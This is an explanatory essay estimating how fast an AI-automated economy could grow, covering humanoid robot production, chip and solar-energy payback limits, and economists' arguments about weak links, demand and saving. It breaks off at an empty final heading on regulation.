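*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly manufacturers could increase production if humanoid robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary people run the factories. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Output had been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing.

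Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would then spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and usually more than two years in Western countries. By the end of 2030, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

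Parts are a bigger problem than buildings, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. Reducers don't need the cleanrooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

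Binder's model reaches 20 million robots about four years after full automation. That is consistent with the upper end of Epoch AI's range if output keeps doubling yearly after 2030, but it falls outside the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. However, the robots in Binder's model can help build the factories, unlike those in Denain and Rivière's estimates.

Production in 2026 has kept up with the earlier trend. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the market researcher Counterpoint, cited in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). In August, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reported that another firm, Smart Analytics Global, expected about 60,000 for the year. That would be nearly four times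 Epoch AI's figure for 2025, or a doubling about every six months. Smart Analytics Global expects growth to slow, with shipments reaching half a million by 2030.

Chinese officials give much higher numbers. One at the industry ministry expects China to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Zhang's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). Production can exceed shipments, and the ministry may count machines that market researchers leave out.

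Few of these robots help to make anything. Entertainment, research and the collection of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and manufacturing for 13%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Most factory and warehouse projects are still trials. The growth shows that companies can assemble humanoids quickly, but the robots are not yet building more robots.

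Tesla's experience fits Epoch AI's estimate of how long conversions take. The company stopped making two car models at its Fremont plant in early May 2026 and announced in October that it had begun making its Optimus robot there. Infobae reports that Tesla has published no production count and that the first robots will gather training data. Tesla had planned to make 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, now aims for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, twice as many as the world's current output of planetary reducers could support.

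The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that carmakers process about 135 billion kilograms of material a year. If they put half of that capacity into 80-kilogram robots, they could in principle make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. But a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output, and Todd warns that some component might run short.

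### The argument about chips

Every robot worker also needs computing power. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem, Binder replied that chips are too small a share of capital to hold back growth. The reader was not convinced, and questioned whether extra spending could make such a complex industry, with its long lead times, grow so fast. Chips might not be the bottleneck at the first doubling but could become one by the fourth. Another reader suggested considering the most advanced chips separately. Production of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits might be hard to expand, whereas production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand.

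Chipmaking could limit growth even though it is a small share of capital. If every worker's replacement needs a chip, a shortage of chips can stop growth whether the industry accounts for 0.1% of output or 10%. Because the industry is small, the economy can easily afford to build ten chip plants instead of one, which helps if money is the obstacle. It helps less if each plant depends on optical equipment that only a few specialists can make. Binder's 71-industry model can't test this, because the official tables at that level group chips with computers and other electronics, so the planner in the model can expand chipmaking as easily as laptop assembly.

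How many chips an automated economy would need is very uncertain. At Binder's central estimate of 130 people per eight-chip server, replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 10 million chips. The upper end of Carlsmith's range for the human brain's computing power is 100 times higher per person, and would require a billion chips. Binder expects better software to reduce the computing needed for a given task, as it has repeatedly done in AI. If he is right, the early doublings could run on chips from plants that companies are already building for other reasons. If a billion chips were needed, making enough to replace American workers alone would probably take many years, and people would keep doing much of the work in the meantime.

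## How soon an energy system can repay the energy that built it

Robots and factories need electricity as well as chips, and the limit on how fast electricity supply can grow is easier to calculate. Building a power plant takes energy, and if an economy runs on one kind of plant, the existing plants must supply that energy. A plant's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it.

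A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels can collect the energy to make more panels. Another reader replied that no law of physics requires this to take a year rather than a day or two, and gave the example of duckweed, a fast-growing pond plant.

### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose an economy's power plants have a combined output of P and a payback time of T years. If all their energy goes into building more plants, then

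dP/dt = P/T

If an energy system repays the energy that built it in T years, output grows exponentially at a rate of 1/T per year and doubles every 0.693T years. A payback time of one year therefore allows a doubling every eight months at best, even if labour, ore and factories cost nothing.

People also want energy for other things. *A Net Energy-based Analysis for a Climate-constrained Sustainable Energy Transition* (2015) defines a "renewable energy investment ratio", the share of available energy that a society puts into building renewable plants. If that share is f and the payback time is T, the growth rate falls to f/T. With a payback time of one year and a fifth of all energy reinvested, supply doubles every three and a half years.

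A small industry can grow faster than 1/T by using energy from elsewhere, as the solar industry did for years. An industry growing at rate g uses gT times as much energy as it produces. Around 2008 the solar industry used 75% more energy than its panels produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), which reports work by Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University. Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, writes that most of the energy the industry used came from fossil fuels and that the panels' output had only just overtaken the industry's use.

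### What present solar power allows

Solar farms now take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, though the time depends on location (Philipps and Warmuth 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*). *Energy and Carbon Payback Times for Modern U.S. Utility Photovoltaic Systems*, from the US government laboratory NREL, estimates 0.5 years in Phoenix and 1.2 years in Seattle, which also covers the energy needed to run a solar farm for 30 years and dispose of it.

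Binder gets a longer payback time, 1.6 years, from the American input-output tables, partly because the definitions of payback differ. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht 2022) measures payback in primary energy, so it credits solar electricity with the energy in the fuel that power plants would otherwise burn, which is more than the energy in the electricity itself. An economy that ran entirely on panels would burn no fuel, so this credit would not apply. A glass furnace that now burns gas would also need electricity, and the panels would have to supply all of it.

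In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder extends the idea of payback to every industry. A steel industry's payback time, for example, is how long it takes to make all the steel needed to build a second steel industry, including the steel in its suppliers' products. He assumes that machines do all the work, plants run almost continuously and nobody builds offices.

| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time if solar farms supply all energy |
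|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With present energy sources, the whole economy can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1.15 a year, which means doubling every seven months. Running everything on today's solar farms lowers the limit to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months. Most of this slowdown comes from the energy needed to build the solar farms, which would limit growth to 0.64 a year even if they only had to power the building of more solar farms. These figures leave out construction delays. Allowing for the switch to clean energy at today's costs, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one.

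Factories that run at night also need batteries or some other backup. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) calculates how much batteries reduce the energy return on investment, which is the electricity a system delivers over its life divided by the primary energy needed to build and maintain it. A system with a return below 1 would never repay that energy. For a Central European mix of 80% wind and 20% solar, the return is between 10.7 and 16 without storage. It falls to between 7.1 and 12.5 with one hour of battery storage, and to between 0.7 and 2.3 with 24 hours.

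Beck presents these figures as benchmarks and doesn't simulate a real grid. The figures also include the energy needed to replace worn-out batteries over decades, which would matter much less in a fast-growing system. Seasonal storage as hydrogen gives a better return, between 3.4 and 7.7. Still, a solar economy that kept its factories running through a German winter on today's batteries would grow much more slowly than Binder's figure of 0.48, and it would grow faster if it built them somewhere sunnier.

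### The minimum energy for making materials

Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy for each kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. Thermodynamics limits how much they can reduce the energy per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least a certain amount of energy, however good the furnace is. This minimum is called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. The table compares it with the energy used by present processes, as assumed in Binder's solar design. A megajoule (MJ) is a million joules, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours.

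| Material | Present processes (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The world's best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment to recover heat or control the reaction, and that equipment takes energy to build.

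The minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero, because copper usually occurs combined with sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than it takes to free the metal. In practice, producing copper still takes energy, because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Some materials have stayed far above their minimum for other reasons. Titanium producers, for example, still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

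Better chemistry could therefore cut the energy needed to make most bulk materials by only a factor of a few. Using less material could save much more, because the energy needed per kilogram varies by only a factor of about ten among most solids, while layers in a solar panel range from a few millimetres to less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

### A solar grid built to last one year

Binder worked out how little material a solar grid would need. He chose solar because it could grow far beyond present energy use. Fossil fuels could repay the energy invested in them just as quickly, but they are finite and emit carbon dioxide. Nuclear plants are large and slow to build, and he expects fusion plants to be even larger and slower to build. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* expected fusion to outperform solar if there were many superhuman AIs, but the AIs would also have to make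 fusion plants quick to build.

Each part of the grid has to last only a year, whereas today's solar panels last for decades. Most of their mass protects them outdoors for that long. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, the extra glass and metal would be more useful in new panels.

The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kilograms for a glass-covered silicon panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture, and silica protects the surface from scratches.

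Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of sunlight into electricity. Commercial silicon panels have almost reached that figure, according to Philipps and Warmuth, and experimental cells made from two perovskite layers have reached 28%. At a sunny site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, each square metre of film would deliver about 40 watts after losses from heat and dust. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, nearly half of it for the plastic, so the film would repay that energy in 28 hours.

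**Cables and converters.** The panels are grouped in fields of about one hectare. Copper cables carry the current at 1,500 volts to a converter in the middle of each field, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. The cables and converter must handle the noon peak, which is several times the average. Today's designers would build the converter with silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy like this. Binder uses ordinary silicon switches, which require a heavier iron core.

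**Transmission.** An aluminium line on steel towers carries the power 1,000 km at ±500,000 volts. A higher voltage needs less aluminium but taller towers. The line contains about 3 kg of aluminium and 13 kg of steel for each kilowatt carried.

**Storage.** Iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. Iron ore takes so little energy to produce that a battery takes only 3.8 MJ to make for each megajoule it can store. Supplying one watt for a twelve-hour night therefore requires a battery that takes about 0.16 MJ to make. But the battery returns only about 55% of the energy put into it, so the grid needs more solar panels. Lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90% but contain about ten times as much material.

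The table shows the energy needed for each watt that reaches the user.

| Part of the grid | Energy to make it (MJ per watt) | Time to repay it | Time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km line | 0.57 | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Whole grid | 0.90 | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into transmission. Without the long line, the payback time would be 4.3 days, and with a line three times as long it would be 28 days. At 1,000 km, batteries shorten the payback time, which would be 12.3 days without them, because they let the line carry power steadily. Losses rise with the square of the current, so a line that carries all its power in the daytime needs about two and a half times as much conductor as one that carries the same energy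 steadily.

### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow energy supply to double every 7 days. This figure includes the energy used to build the grid but not the energy used to build the factories that make its parts. The omission hardly matters in today's economy, because the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. If the economy doubled every few weeks, most smelters would be only a few weeks old and would have produced little metal over which to spread that energy.

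Binder's example is a pot for smelting aluminium. It takes 2.6 million MJ to build and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 million MJ. The pot uses as much energy in about 16 days as it took to build. If the average pot is also 16 days old, aluminium takes twice as much energy to produce as it would if building pots took none.

The average age of equipment in an economy growing at a rate g is 1/g. Faster growth makes the equipment younger and lengthens the payback time:

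T = T₀ + gC

Here T₀ is the 10.4 days for the grid itself. C measures how much energy the factories tie up, and Binder puts it at 154 when time is measured in days. Nearly a third of that comes from aluminium smelting and almost a fifth from making transmission towers. Since g can be at most 1/T,

Cg² + T₀g = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 per day. The payback time is then 18.7 days, and energy supply doubles every 13 days.

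Delays add a few more days. Refining copper and nickel with electricity takes about a week, and a field of panels laid at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build. Aluminium pots and porcelain kilns would take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly.

| What the calculation includes | g per year | Doubling time |
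|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 35 | 7 days |
| Grid only, with delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Grid and factories | 20 | 13 days |
| Grid and factories, with delays | 16 | 16 days |
| Grid and factories, with as much capital as today's industries use, no delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

Binder also tried the design with and without batteries and the long line, and with delays of up to twelve days for transport or waiting at every step of the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

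The building times for factories are Claude's estimates and are far shorter than any in the historical record. But even if every factory took a year to build instead of about three weeks, with the energy spent evenly over the year, the same equations would still give a doubling time of about seven weeks.

### Testing the design

Nobody makes this film at scale, so Binder estimated the energy for depositing its thin layers from the thermodynamic minimum and typical losses in mature processes. Evidence from silicon suggests he may be too optimistic. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki 2026) lists 16.6 to 19.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square metre (60 to 72 MJ) just for turning finished silicon wafers into cells, at least fifteen times as much as Binder allows for his whole panel.

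Perovskite layers need less heat than silicon cells do, so the comparison probably overstates the energy needed to make the film. But if making the film did take as much energy as that one step, the grid's energy payback time would rise from 10 days to between 35 and 40 days. Energy supply could then no longer double every 16 days, though it could still double much faster than it ever has.

The batteries depend on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon. It would have to last for most of a year, or nearly 9,000 hours, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. If it doesn't last, Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst that would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%, so the grid would need somewhat more panels.

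Film that fell apart early would also slow growth less than one might expect. If the number of panels doubled every 16 days, there would be about fifty newer panels for each one that failed after three months, so growth would slow by only about 2%. If panels lasted only a month, about a quarter of the fleet's potential output would be missing at any time.

Wind and hail are harder to dismiss because they can destroy a whole region's panels at once. One commenter on payback times argued that engineers would eventually have to stop making panels lighter, because they would become too fragile to survive windstorms on Earth. Binder includes 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down. That may be enough in a calm desert, but nobody has tried it over thousands of square kilometres.

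The batteries hold one night's supply, which would not last through several cloudy days. Factories could shut down and wait for the sun, but an aluminium pot that cools and solidifies takes a week or more to heat up again. Longer storage, or lines from several regions with different weather, would add to the payback time. Building the factories next to the panels in a reliably sunny place would avoid much of that increase and remove most of the transmission line.

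Binder compared the weight of his factories with that of the capital American industries use today. Most of the largest items were up to six times lighter, and two were heavier. The vehicles that deliver materials over the final stretch were 19 times lighter, because Binder assumes they run around the clock. Even when the calculation gives the grid's factories as much capital as today's industries use, it ends at a doubling every 32 days, leaving out construction delays. The short payback time therefore depends more on the light, short-lived grid than on unusually light factories.

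### Why the economy would grow more slowly

The 16-day figure is an upper limit on growth in energy supply. It counts the energy needed to build the grid and the factories that make it, but assumes that everything else needed to build those factories is available as fast as needed. For example, an aluminium smelting pot needs a steel shell, and the calculation includes the energy to make that steel but not the expansion of the steelworks that supplies it. Adding any such requirement can only lower the growth rate.

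Binder's tables suggest that even if the grid could double in 16 days, the rest of the economy would double much more slowly. If energy were completely free, an automated economy using present production methods could grow at a continuous rate of about 1.5 a year, up from 1.15. It would still take five and a half months to double, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit its growth.

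He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. Vehicles, robots and chips might, but how fast factories could make them is much harder to work out from basic physics than the energy in a sheet of plastic. A 16-day doubling would also need the right mix of factories, and ordinary construction firms and toolmakers would have to build the first ones that make this film.

The short-lived film may not be the best choice if the rest of the economy grows more slowly. In an economy that doubled once a year, replacing the whole one-year grid every year would take only about 3% of its energy, but a lot of mining, transport and robot time. Builders would probably prefer something sturdier with a payback time of a month or two, which would still be short enough to keep energy from limiting growth.

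### Fruit flies and algae

For their nanotechnology estimate, Davidson and Hadshar used two animals with brains: fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, whose numbers take about six weeks to double. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* objected to treating these rates as an upper limit. The reader argued that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, and compared this to a cheetah's speed, which doesn't limit how fast a machine can travel.

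Fruit flies aren't good evidence that machines could match their speed, though they don't set a limit either. They show how fast a complicated body can assemble itself when rich food is already there. A fly gets its energy from sugar and yeast, and the plants that made the sugar took months to grow. An economy has to collect its own energy and refine its own materials, and those steps take most of the time and energy in Binder's design.

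Another reader suggested breeding large numbers of fly-like creatures and merging them, through something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots that could build ordinary factories. This might solve an early shortage of robots, if anyone could design such creatures. But the creatures would still need food, and the factories they built would need as much steel and electricity as any others.

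Algae are a better comparison because they run on sunlight. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes them as solar-powered, self-replicating factories that can double in less than a day. The fastest species double every couple of hours. Their ribosomes are molecular machines that can assemble an enormous variety of proteins from genetic instructions.

Algae grow that fast when each cell has plenty of light. Once they cover a pond, they shade one another, and the sunlight falling on the surface limits their growth. Photosynthesis captures at most about 5% of that sunlight, or 10 watts per square metre at Binder's sunny site. Dry algae contain roughly 20 MJ per kilogram, so growing 100 grams on each square metre would take a little over two days. Binder's solar film weighs the same and repays the energy used to make it in 28 hours, so the film alone is about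 as fast as algae. The rest of the 16-day payback time comes from the cables, lines, batteries and factories. Algae don't need these, but they also can't generate electricity, hold up a building or send energy across a continent.

Engineered organisms might do some of these things, but they would be hard to control. One commenter pointed out that an organism that made useful chemicals on command would use up energy that its wild relatives spend on growing. If it could evolve, mutants that stopped making the chemicals would take over, and if it couldn't, viruses and parasites would adapt to it and keep its numbers down.

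### What nanotechnology could escape

Very small machines could avoid some of biology's weaknesses, but the same physics would limit how they store and transmit energy. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and the strength of those bonds limits how much it can hold, however precisely its atoms are arranged. A long power line needs thick enough metal to keep its losses down. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double its energy supply.

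An economy could grow faster if it used energy where it collected it. Without long lines or batteries, the limit would be the thickness of the solar film, which has to be at least a few hundred nanometres to absorb sunlight. The payback time for panels, short cables and converters alone is 1.7 days with present processes and 0.4 days at the thermodynamic minimum. Binder therefore can't rule out a doubling time of several days on energy grounds. Such an economy would have to stop work every evening, and it could make things only from nearby materials and parts.

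## Economic and political reasons for slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points a year to growth. They doubt that machines will take over every task, and they expect people's wants, savings and laws to hold back some of what machines could do. These reasons have little to do with the energy needed to make a solar panel.

### What economists say about full automation

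Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made one of the best-known low estimates. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. The figure drops below 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Acemoglu's estimate is also for a much weaker technology than AGI. He used ratings of which tasks language models could automate, and Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade.

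In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked instead what would happen if AI could replace people in most or all tasks. They defined explosive growth as a year in which gross world product rises more than 30% above its previous peak. After weighing three arguments for it and nine against, they thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive. They gave about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth this century, and thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because the prediction relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions that economists have observed. Erdil is also the forecaster whose median date for a thousandfold rise in energy use was 2177.

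One of their arguments answers the objection that growth must fade if returns to capital diminish even slightly. Suppose output is AK^β, where K is capital and A is productivity, and automated research raises A. If λ measures how strongly research responds to spending and φ how quickly new ideas get harder to find, growth speeds up whenever

λ/φ + β > 1

With published estimates of λ and φ, this holds for β as low as 0.68, so research could make up for strongly diminishing returns. But Philip Trammell, an economist interviewed in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, points out that such models set no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. However many engineers a factory brings in to improve an assembly line, they can achieve only so much in five minutes. He thinks the models could be too optimistic for this reason, but they could also be too pessimistic, because AI might overcome the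 difficulty people have in dividing a large project among themselves.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveyed the theoretical work and found that automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. The paper also considered an economy that depends on an input it can't make, such as land. If a constant 5% of income goes to that input, growth eventually settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times today. With technology improving 1% a year, output would double every three and a half years. That is much slower than doubling every year, but much faster than any growth a rich country has sustained.

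Even in a model by two economists known for forecasting slow growth, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*). They cite several papers that reach similar conclusions about automating the production of both goods and ideas, including one by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that the standard forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen. He calls this "a claim about technology rather than economics" and says it may be right.

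### Weak links

An economy may be limited by the tasks it does worst, as a chain is by its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Making the computer faster hardly helps once the person is the slow part.

Economists describe how easily one task can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, an economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames for bicycles. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still give limited output. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

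(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive machines doing a third of all tasks would raise output by less than a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ, though, and Young has estimated 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour in general.

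They then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. These figures come from the March 2026 version. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040.

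In their second simulation, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model breaks down. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because automation will come sooner.

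The historical figures behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when companies automated them. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1. Small errors also matter a great deal in the long run. Suppose the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth in income per person then settles at

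Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly automation feeds on itself. Their estimate for Φ is 0.95, which gives 19% a year with population growing at 1%. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode.

In both simulations, machines take over tasks gradually, at a pace inferred from the past. This makes them a reasonable guide to the years before AGI if progress stays gradual, but it may not, and the simulations can't show how long that period will last. Trammell gives the example of a colleague who had to email him and then discuss the email with him on a call. AI could have written the email, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. AI would have saved her work only if it could also handle the call, and then it would have saved her all of it. If many jobs are like this, automation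 will affect growth later than task-by-task models predict, and then more suddenly.

### One task in twenty

Binder replies to the weak-link argument that freed workers could take on the remaining tasks, so output could still grow twentyfold if people were needed for one task in twenty. In the table above, automating all but a twentieth of the economy multiplies output by only 3.6 at σ = 0.3, because the formula assumes that workers stay in their old jobs. The next table extends the formula to let workers move. It assumes that people did all the tasks at first, that the tasks are equal in size and that anyone can do any of them.

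| Freed workers who move to the remaining tasks | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 10 | 58 |
| All | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Binder's figure of twentyfold growth assumes that the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions and that all workers move into the tasks machines can't do. If producers can use even slightly less human work per unit of output, output can grow further. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, a thousandfold expansion would require machines to do all but about one task in 126 if all workers moved, and all but one in ten million if none did. Whether the remaining tasks limit growth much therefore depends mostly on whether people can learn them. Twentyfold growth would take at least several years, which is long enough to train electricians but perhaps not to train enough surgeons.

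Growth also depends on which tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti suggest several examples, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last two have much to do with building factories. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which machines reproduce themselves without human help, so capital grows rapidly even though producing what people consume still takes human labour. A country's industry could then double every year while its number of nursery places hardly changed.

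The nursery places would become very expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease. When productivity rises in factories but not in nurseries, nurseries must still raise wages to keep their staff from leaving for better-paid jobs, so their prices rise relative to those of factory goods. Binder accepts this but points out that it wouldn't stop physical production from growing.

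Checking the machines' work is a more difficult exception, because every factory might need it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that human verification would be the ultimate weak link, even if AI did 99% of all other work. By Binder's reasoning, if people were needed for only one task in a hundred, output could still grow a hundredfold, but only if most people could learn to do work such as inspecting a chemical plant's control software. People could choose to give up oversight, unlike tasks that machines can't do, so how much it slowed growth would depend on how much control they insisted on keeping.

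### Who would buy the output

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would be buying a car every other day. The reader argued that companies make things because somebody eventually wants them, so the economy can't grow faster than people's wants as long as people stay in control. Another commenter replied that automated factories don't need customers, just as a player in a computer game can build factories without anyone to buy the products. The factories' owners might be in an arms race, or might want to remake the world to suit their religion. The first reader agreed that this was possible but thought such cases were far from how an economy normally works.

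Ordinary consumer demand could absorb the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, even without custom-built mansions or round-the-clock personal care. A tenfold expansion is a little over three doublings, and a thousandfold expansion would take almost seven more. It is hard to name household purchases that would require that much steel and electricity. Beyond the first few doublings, lack of demand is therefore a strong objection, unless governments or wealthy owners have large projects of their own.

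Another commenter asked whether people could afford the products if robots drove down wages while the boom pushed up energy and material prices. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. If they fell, more of the economy's income would go to the owners of machines, who tend to save more of their income than workers do. This would probably speed up investment, though it might be bad for workers.

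### How much people would save

The new factories would themselves buy most of the output in a fast-growing economy, provided their owners kept reinvesting. Economists often model that decision by asking how people would divide their income between present and future enjoyment. If the economy could grow at a rate r by reinvesting everything, the rate that people would choose is

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. In a survey that Binder cites, more than 200 economists gave an average value of 1.35 for η.

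With η at 1.5 and ρ at 0.1, Binder's main growth rate of 0.59 falls to about 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 14 months to a little over two years. If people thought that war or runaway AI might well destroy their investments, ρ could be much higher. With ρ at 0.3, the economy would double every three and a half years.

Binder also gives a simpler example of an economy that would double every ten months if it reinvested all its output, but doubles every 20 months because it reinvests only half. Halving reinvestment in his main estimate would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to a little over two years.

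Growth would be slower in the early years because the economy would have too few machine shops and power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how soon the output of utilities would double if people limited their saving but never consumed less than they do now. Plants run almost continuously in all these cases.

| Maximum share of output saved | First doubling, no construction lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Further time to second doubling, six-month lag |
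|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

Without lags, utilities would double in just under six years even if people saved only 20%, which is close to the current US private investment rate of about 18% of GDP. Saving more than about 70% wouldn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

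Several economists think people would save more than they do now. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI worker costs $15,000, a saving rate of 20% is enough for growth of 30% a year. The rate would have to be 40% if the machines wore out at about 30% a year, but some East Asian countries have saved that much. Trammell and Korinek show that, for any fixed η, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if machines keep getting better at making machines. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* adds a competitive motive. If a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth, each household saves to get ahead of the others, and interest rates might reach 10% to 16% without anyone gaining an advantage.

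These models apply today's preferences to an economy where investments might return 50% a year, which no country has experienced. Binder says he has no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such conditions. But his results show that even ordinary saving rates would allow growth well beyond the historical record, so people would have to save very little to prevent such growth.

### Regulation and restraint

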